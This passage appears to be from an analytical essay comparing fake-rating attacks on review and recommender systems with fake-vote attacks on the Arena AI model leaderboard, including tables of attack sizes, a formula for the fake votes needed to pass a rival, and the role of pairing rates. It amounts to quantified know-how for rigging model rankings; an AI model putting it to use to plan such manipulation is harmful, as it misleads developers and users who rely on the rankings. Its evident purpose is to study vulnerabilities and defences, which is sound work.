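Ten honest reviews per item are also too few to determine the order of the items. If each rating has a random error of one star, an average of ten has a 95% margin of about 0.6 stars, fifteen times the distance between neighbors in the example. Reducing the margin to that distance would take about 2,300 reviews per item. Reducing it to the average gap among Arena's top fifteen models in November, 2.4 points, would take about 80,000 votes per model.

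### Attack sizes side by side

The next table compares attacks from both fields. A dash means the attack had many targets or the target's own total is unknown.

| Attack | Fake input | Share of the target's honest input | Share of all honest input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujisaki and Yang, ten seed reviews | 2 ratings on two items | 10% | 0.4% | overall error almost unchanged |
| Lappas and colleagues, average hotel | 50 reviews | about 10% | 0.002% | could pass any competitor in certain markets |
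| Lam and Riedl, user-based | 25 profiles with 85,000 ratings | 0.9% or more | 8.5% | predicted rating up 1.03 stars |
| Push designed around the formula, 943-user file | 19 profiles with 1,900 ratings | – | 1.9% | in the top ten for 65% of users |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues, LLaMA-13B | 126 votes | 5.2% | 0.008% | up 1 place |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 322 votes | 0.7% | 0.02% | up 1 place |
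| Min and colleagues, every-battle voting | up to 5,000 votes | – | 0.3% | up 5 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues, every-battle voting | under 2,000 votes | – | under 2% | many models up 2 to 3 places |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues, chosen additions | 9 votes | – | 0.02% | new leader |

Shilling researchers didn't propose a way to convert their figures into votes on a leaderboard, so anyone who uses the figures to predict a number of votes has to choose a conversion. The next table applies four conversions to the file in which Claude needed 322 fake votes to rise one place.

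| Figure from research on ratings | Fake votes it predicts for Claude | Compared with the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two fake ratings | 2 | 160 times too few |
| Fake ratings equal to 10% of the item's own | about 4,800 | 15 times too many |
| Fake users equal to 0.3% of real ones, each casting 3.5 votes | about 5,600 | 17 times too many |
| Fake ratings equal to 8.5% of all ratings | about 142,000 | 440 times too many |

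The 10% figure is more accurate for LLaMA-13B, where it predicts 244 votes and the simulation needed 126. It comes closer because LLaMA-13B needed a larger share of its own votes than Claude did, probably because it had a wider score gap to close. Without knowing the score gap, we can't tell beforehand which model the figure will fit.

### Is a selective attack more efficient?

Fujisaki and Yang report that an attack with two ratings does more damage than one spread over many items. The leaderboard simulations seem to contradict this. Min and colleagues found that voting in all 20,000 battles raised a model about twice as far as voting only in the battles that included that model.

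The contradiction disappears when we compare the number of fake votes instead of the number of battles. If models are drawn evenly from a pool of 129, the target appears in about 775 of 50,000 battles. Voting only in those battles raised the target 13 places. Voting in every battle took between 25,000 and 30,000 votes to produce the same gain, or 32 to 39 times as many. Fleisig and colleagues also note that votes in the target's own battles have a more concentrated effect.

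In Min and colleagues' test where the site never showed the target, 20,000 fake votes in other battles raised the target five or six places. Target-only voting gained five places with about 310 votes, so one vote in the target's own battles was worth roughly 55 to 65 votes elsewhere. This makes sense because a win for the target brings it closer to every model above it, while a loss for one rival mostly helps the target against that rival.

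The gains also roughly add up, since the target's own battles gave five places and the others gave five, while voting in every battle gained ten with the full record. Voting in every battle therefore includes the selective attack and adds many weaker votes.

Adding votes in other battles increased the attack's total effect on leaderboards, whereas spreading the attack over more items reportedly weakened it in the review simulation. One likely reason is that the broad review attack also raises the worst item's closest rivals, while voting in every battle helps only one model.

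Fleisig and colleagues' fixed rule of voting for the weaker model whenever the target is absent is the closest thing to a broad attack on a leaderboard. Like the broad attack on reviews, it reduces the differences between competitors. But on a leaderboard, this brings the models above the target closer to it, so the target's fake wins can move it past more of them. That may be why the fixed rule worked so well near the top.

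### New models

Even so, the older research suggests that new entries are especially vulnerable. Attacks worked best on films with few ratings and items without reviews. Fake votes likewise move a model most easily when it has few honest votes, as November's leader did.

Attacks with sincere votes on chosen prompts also worked best where data were scarce. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which it ranked highest. Models tended to gain more places when that language had fewer battles, and the number of battles was the strongest factor in the regression. Luck in small samples probably explains part of this pattern, but both luck and manipulation can distort rankings that a site publishes from small samples.

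Protection grows steadily with each honest vote, but no fixed number of votes makes a model safe, because the number needed depends on how close the next model's score is. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, if the company behind the model had tested more than ten models in parallel. A model with 2,000 votes still moves by one point for every six fake ones.

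The two fields also measure attacks differently. Shilling researchers often count fake profiles, which vary greatly in how many ratings they contain, and may call an attack a success when it changes a prediction or a recommendation list. A leaderboard attack succeeds when a model's rank changes. In Fujisaki and Yang's simulation, some of the damage also comes from honest users who follow the false averages. The effect of two fake ratings therefore depends on the strength of the popularity bias. Arena voting has no equivalent setting, so the result can't be converted into a number of votes.

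### Three numbers that would help

A prediction for target-only voting needs the score gap $g$ in points, the target's number of honest votes $N$, and the fraction $s$ of battles in which the target appears. For evenly matched models, the number of fake votes $V$ and the number of battles $B$ are approximately

$$V\approx\frac{gN}{347},\qquad B\approx\frac{V}{s}$$

The simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues allow a partial test. The number of votes needed to raise a model past its neighbor gives the gap between them, and the formula can then use that gap to predict how many votes it takes to push the neighbor down instead.

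Raising Claude above GPT-4o mini took 322 votes, which implies a gap of 2.3 points. From that gap, the formula predicts that pushing GPT-4o mini below Claude takes about 130 votes. It took 163 in the simulation. For all eight neighboring pairs at the top and bottom of the board, the prediction is within a factor of two of the simulated number. The largest miss is for Gemini 1.5 Pro's fall to third place, which took 454 votes against a predicted 234. The test supports the formula's use of honest votes, but not its use of published score gaps, because the gaps here come from the simulations.

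The pairing rate $s$ has the largest effect on how many battles an attacker must go through. If November's runner-up on the main text board appeared in 34% of battles, the 240 or so fake wins it needed to catch the leader would take about 700 battles. At 3.3%, they would take 7,300, and if all 427 models were drawn equally often, about 51,000. A higher rate also brings in honest votes faster, so a slow attacker would need more fake votes than the formula gives.

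Min and colleagues tested the effect of the pairing rate. When the target appeared 90% as often as in an even draw, 20,000 battles of target-only voting gained it five places. At 50%, it gained three, and at 30%, one. Every-battle voting was much less sensitive to the pairing rate, with gains of nine, eight and six or seven places at the same three rates. Predicting the effect of that kind of attack would also require knowing how many rivals are just above the target, which was the best predictor in Fleisig and colleagues' regression.

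Arena publishes the scores, and some versions of its board also list each model's vote total. An outsider could estimate a model's pairing rate by recording these totals on two dates and dividing the model's new votes by all the new votes on the board.
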